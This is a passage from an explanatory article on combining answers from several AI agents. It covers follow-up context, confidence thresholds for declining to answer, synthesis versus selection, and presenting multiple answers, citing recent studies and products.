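Selection also becomes harder when the user follows up. Suppose agents A, B and C each suggest restaurants, and the system shows the user only B's list. The user replies, "Book the second one." Agents A and C have only their own lists in their conversation histories, so they may book the wrong restaurant or ask what the user means.

The simplest remedy is to send every agent the conversation as the user saw it, including other agents' replies. This works with agents that accept a full history with each query, as many APIs do. It makes every query longer and shares one provider's answers with the others. A voice assistant that keeps its own history may not accept a replacement. The transcript also leaves out whatever agent B found but did not mention, such as the restaurant's booking page.

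The system could instead keep sending follow-up questions to B until the subject changes. B would then have the earlier conversation, but the system would not choose among agents for those questions. The selector also needs the history. In the Japanese chat experiment, it lost nearly all of its advantage without the two preceding utterances.

When agents write code, the project's files can hold much of the state they share. Wang and Zheng's system closes all losing workspaces once it accepts a winner, because their files are out of date, and the next round can start from the winner's version. But the files don't record why the winning agent made its choices or what it tried first. A written summary from the winner to the other agents could help. Kozuchi's agent already writes a similar summary for itself when it moves from one stage of a repair to the next.

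Current tools do not handle this smoothly. One user of Cursor's parallel agents reported that sending all of them a second query was unstable and difficult. The user also found it hard to show one model's work to the others, because changes went back only to the original folder.

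## Should the system always return one of the answers?

A selector that only ranks responses has to return one even if all of them are wrong. This can happen often. In the 2022 test of commercial assistants, 36% of the questions had no accepted answer. A system could instead decline to answer, write a new answer from the responses, or show the user several and let them decide.

### Declining to answer

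To decline to return any of the responses, a system needs a minimum score, or threshold. If the best response scores below it, the system can report that it has no reliable answer, call more agents or pass the question to a person.

The right threshold depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong answer costs L, and declining is worth 0. If an answer has probability p of being right, returning it is worth p − L(1 − p) on average, so the system should return it only if

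p > L / (1 + L)

When the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one, the confidence threshold for answering is 50%. *TIAR* (2026) derives this figure for a method of training models to decline. When the penalty is four times the reward, the threshold is 80%. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) traces this kind of rule to a 1970 paper by Chow.

The rule needs a probability, and a selector's score may not be one. A score is calibrated if, for example, answers that score 0.8 are right 80% of the time. A selector can rank answers well with badly calibrated scores, because ranking depends only on their order. With reward models trained on comparisons, only the differences between scores for the same query are meaningful, so a score of 3 could mean "good" for one query and "least bad" for another.

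Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, fix the zero point by letting labellers reject every response. Their model treats rejection as one more option with a score of 0. A response's score is the natural logarithm of the odds that a labeller would choose it over rejecting everything. With a single response, a score of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1, or a 73% chance of acceptance.

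One system collects responses in small batches, stops when one passes a threshold, and can decline to answer if none does. In a test based on film reviews, ordinary best-of-N selection returned more than twice as many unacceptable responses with 32 candidates as with one. The new system cut such failures by 70%. But any system can reduce its failures by declining more often, so the 70% figure means little without the share of queries the system still answered.

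### Setting the threshold from a small sample

A designer can set a threshold without calibrated scores by grading a sample of the selector's choices and seeing how accuracy changes with the score. In this invented example, the designer has graded the selected answers to 200 queries. The last two columns show the number of right answers minus a penalty for each wrong one.

| Threshold | Queries answered | Right answers | Accuracy when it answers | Total value, mistake costs 1 | Total value, mistake costs 4 |
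|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 (100%) | 144 | 72% | 88 | −80 |
| 0.6 | 160 (80%) | 134 | 84% | 108 | 30 |
| 0.8 | 120 (60%) | 110 | 92% | 100 | 70 |
| 0.9 | 80 (40%) | 76 | 95% | 72 | 60 |

Raising the threshold improves accuracy but reduces coverage, the share of queries that the system answers. The best of these thresholds is 0.6 if the penalty for a mistake is 1 and 0.8 if it is 4. Of the 40 answers that scored between 0.6 and 0.8, 24 (60%) were right. That is above the 50% that the formula requires when the penalty is 1, but below the 80% that it requires when the penalty is 4.

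Small samples leave accuracy very uncertain. If 76 of 80 answers are right, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 88% to 98%. The designer should also check the chosen threshold on fresh queries. The sample has to consist of winning answers from the full pool of agents, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually an overestimate. A threshold set for five agents may therefore be too low for 20.

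Having a program compare the judge's score with a fixed number is more reliable than asking a model to apply the threshold itself. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* gave open models a scoring rule in the prompt, and raising the stated reward for declining barely changed how often they declined. The paper also cites a study in which an explicit "I don't know" instruction made Llama 3 8B answer far fewer questions.

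### Writing a new answer

In synthesis, a model writes a new answer from the responses. One agent may have the right dates and another the right costs, so the new answer can be better than any single response and can beat the oracle. In LLM-Blender's second stage, a small model merges the top-ranked responses, and PatchFusion does something similar for code without a language model. But the model writing the new answer can also drop a correct part, keep a wrong one or add a new error.

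*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) popularized synthesis. Six open models answer a query, and the models in the next layer read those answers and write improved ones. A final model combines the last layer's answers. With three layers, the system scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, ahead of GPT-4o. A smaller version with two layers scored 59.3%, and WizardLM 8x22B alone scored 51.3%.

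*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) questioned whether the mixture was responsible for the gain. It combined repeated samples from one strong model, which did better than mixing models on many popular benchmarks, especially when the models in the mixture differed in quality. A weak model adds variety but also gives the writer worse material. The paper also found some situations where mixing could help.

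The evidence for combining answers is more favourable in machine translation, probably because a system can replace one phrase without rewriting the rest. *Don't Rank, Combine! Combining Machine Translation Hypotheses Using Quality Estimation* (2024) used a model that estimates translation quality to combine candidate translations. This beat choosing a single translation at every pool size from 5 to 200, and matched the oracle for pools of 5, 10 and 25. All of these results rely on an automatic quality score.

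### Combining answers or solving the problem again

If a synthesised answer is right when all the candidates were wrong, the model that wrote it may have combined their correct steps or solved the problem afresh. Farmanfarmaian (2026), in *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, separated these possibilities by having the same model answer again without seeing the candidates. The study used a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 60 problems from two mathematics competitions. Each set of candidates contained four solutions.

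| Correct candidates | Synthesis | Fresh attempt | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 27.7% | 0% |
| One | 67.2% | 43.0% | 15.6% |
| Two or more | 88.7% | 59.7% | 96.0% |

When every candidate was wrong, synthesis sometimes found the right answer, but reading the candidates did more harm than good. On one of the two competitions, 84.5% of the wrong answers from synthesis matched a candidate's answer, compared with 37.1% of those from fresh attempts made without the candidates. Copying may not fully explain the harm, since accuracy also fell by 16.4 points when the model was shown solutions to unrelated problems.

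Synthesis was most useful when exactly one candidate was correct, because voting usually missed the correct answer. A good judge might have found it too, but Farmanfarmaian did not test one. When at least two candidates were correct, synthesis still got 11.3% of the problems wrong. Voting appeared to do better on these problems, but the test was too small to confirm that.

The model can combine partial results when they fit together in a simple way. In a constructed task, two wrong candidate answers each contained one of the two numbers needed for a sum. Synthesis produced the right answer 76.7% of the time, while fresh attempts never did.

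These results cover one small model that was not trained in synthesis. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) trains a model to write a final solution from several candidates, aiming to recover correct answers that voting would reject. A model trained this way may be less easily misled.

### Selection and synthesis from the same pool

*When Agents Disagree* (Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev, 2026) compared the two methods on 42 tasks, including coding, ethics, creative writing and summarisation. Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro responded to each task. In one method, a panel of three judges selected one of the responses, and in the other, Claude Sonnet wrote a new response from all three. The judges then compared each result with a separate response from Opus, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement over a single Opus call.

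| Method | Win rate, original judges | Win rate, two independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Judges select a response | 81.0% | 61.1% |
| Agents vote for a response | 49.6% | 50.6% |
| Claude Sonnet writes a new response | 17.9% | 31.2% |

The original judges had also made the selection, so they were partly grading their own choices. With independent judges, the gap between selection and synthesis fell from 63 points to 30. The original judges also differed widely from one another, with Sonnet giving the selected responses a win rate of 95.8% and DeepSeek giving them 59.5%.

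Maryanskyy and colleagues conclude that blending destroys the advantage of having one outstanding response. Their choice of writer could also explain some of the loss. Sonnet is less capable than Opus, so its rewrite of Opus's response could be worse than the original regardless of what it took from the others.

Synthesis did much better on research questions. In *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), three models, without using search, answered 100 questions from DRACO, a benchmark of complex research tasks. Grok 4.6 then analyzed the three responses in detail and, in a second call, wrote the final answer from that analysis. The researchers also tried synthesis in one call. DeepSeek scored the results against a checklist for each task.

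| Answer | Average score |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 alone | 50.19 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.65 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.81 |
| Synthesis in one call | 69.12 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.52 |
| Synthesis in two calls | 70.98 |
| Oracle choosing one model's response | 72.35 |

The two-call version clearly beat two of the three models, but its lead over Claude was too small to rule out chance, and the two each won on 49 tasks. The whole process generated about three times as many tokens as Claude alone. A selector would match the two-call version by closing a quarter of the gap between Claude and the oracle, as some selectors tested elsewhere have done.

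The synthesised answer scored higher than the oracle's choice on 42 tasks, so combining responses can produce a better answer than any in the pool. On a question about New Zealand's structural-steel market, the synthesised answer used GPT's employment figures and Claude's method for estimating missing data. It scored 88.1, while the best single response scored 81.7.

The final answer scored lower than all three responses on a question about insurance for investigative journalists. The analysis had excluded a ranking of insurers because nobody had compared their policy wordings, and the answer lost marks for leaving it out. Some users would prefer that caution, so the low score doesn't necessarily mean the answer was worse.

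The two studies probably disagree partly because they scored answers differently. On a checklist, an answer earns credit for each point it covers, which suits merged answers. The judges in the study by Maryanskyy and colleagues compared whole responses, so a muddled argument could hurt an answer more than an extra fact helped it.

Merging also tends to lose points that only one model made. Wu and colleagues found that the two-call version kept 99.1% of the checklist points that all three models covered, 85.7% of those that two covered, and 51.1% of those that only one covered. *Why one AI is better than four* (Azhar and Warren, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which blended answers kept only about a quarter of the good ideas that came from a single model.

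Letting the agents discuss the question may not solve this. Azhar and Warren also report an Anthropic experiment in which four agents had to decide together, but only one or a few had the facts that pointed to the right option. Most model families chose correctly in 17–36% of runs, but Claude Mythos 5 did so in about 85%. A single agent with all the evidence was right nearly every time. This favours giving every response to one writer over asking the agents to reach a consensus.

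### Showing several answers

A system can also leave the choice to the user. In March 2026, Microsoft added Model Council to Researcher, the research agent in Copilot. According to *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model each write a complete report. A judge model then writes a cover letter that describes where the reports agree, where they differ in size, framing or interpretation, and what each one adds. The user also gets both full reports and can check the cover letter against them. The feature requires membership of Frontier, Microsoft's early-access programme.

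Perplexity, an AI search company, launched its own Model Council in February 2026. CIOL, a technology news site, reports that three models answer the query and a synthesis step then combines their answers into one, resolving conflicts where it can. The combined answer marks where the models agreed and disagreed. This is quicker to read than two reports, but the user relies more on the synthesis step to flag every important difference.

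Microsoft's announcement gives no test results for Council. Microsoft did publish a gain of 7.0 points on DRACO over the best system in the benchmark's original paper, but that result is for a different feature called Critique. Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent* explains that in Critique, GPT drafts a report and Claude reviews and improves it. The company ran the DRACO test itself, with GPT-5.2 as the judge. The study by Wu and colleagues is independent and uses a process similar to Perplexity's, but it tested neither product.

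Showing users where models agree can also mislead them, because models make some of the same errors. Thomson Reuters, which sells information services to lawyers and other professionals, therefore recommends designing systems to preserve disagreement. Users still need a source they can check, even when the system labels an answer "both models agree."

### Which option suits which task

For a question with one checkable answer, such as a calculation or a closing time, selection with a threshold is usually best. Synthesis can spoil a correct answer, and the user gains little from reading several versions of it. *BIT.UA at BioASQ 14B* (Ribeiro, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that could either select or synthesise answers to biomedical questions. It reports that the judge was especially effective for yes/no answers, names and lists, which the judge could check against the retrieved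 documents.

Synthesis can help more with open-ended reports, because different agents may cover different parts of the question. In the previous year's contest, the same team found that merging several models' answers lost some relevant content but substantially improved the ratings from human evaluators. A designer can reduce the risk of a bad merge by adding the synthesised report to the original candidates and letting the judge choose among them. The judge should check for missing points and unsupported claims, since a merged report may win merely because it is longer.

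For a high-stakes decision, such as whether to sign a contract or start a treatment, the disagreement between agents can be the most useful result. If two agents recommend different treatments because one assumed the patient's kidneys are healthy, a merged recommendation could hide the assumption that a doctor needs to check. The system should show both answers with their sources and let a qualified person decide. This makes sense only when a mistake would be worse than the extra time that person spends reading.
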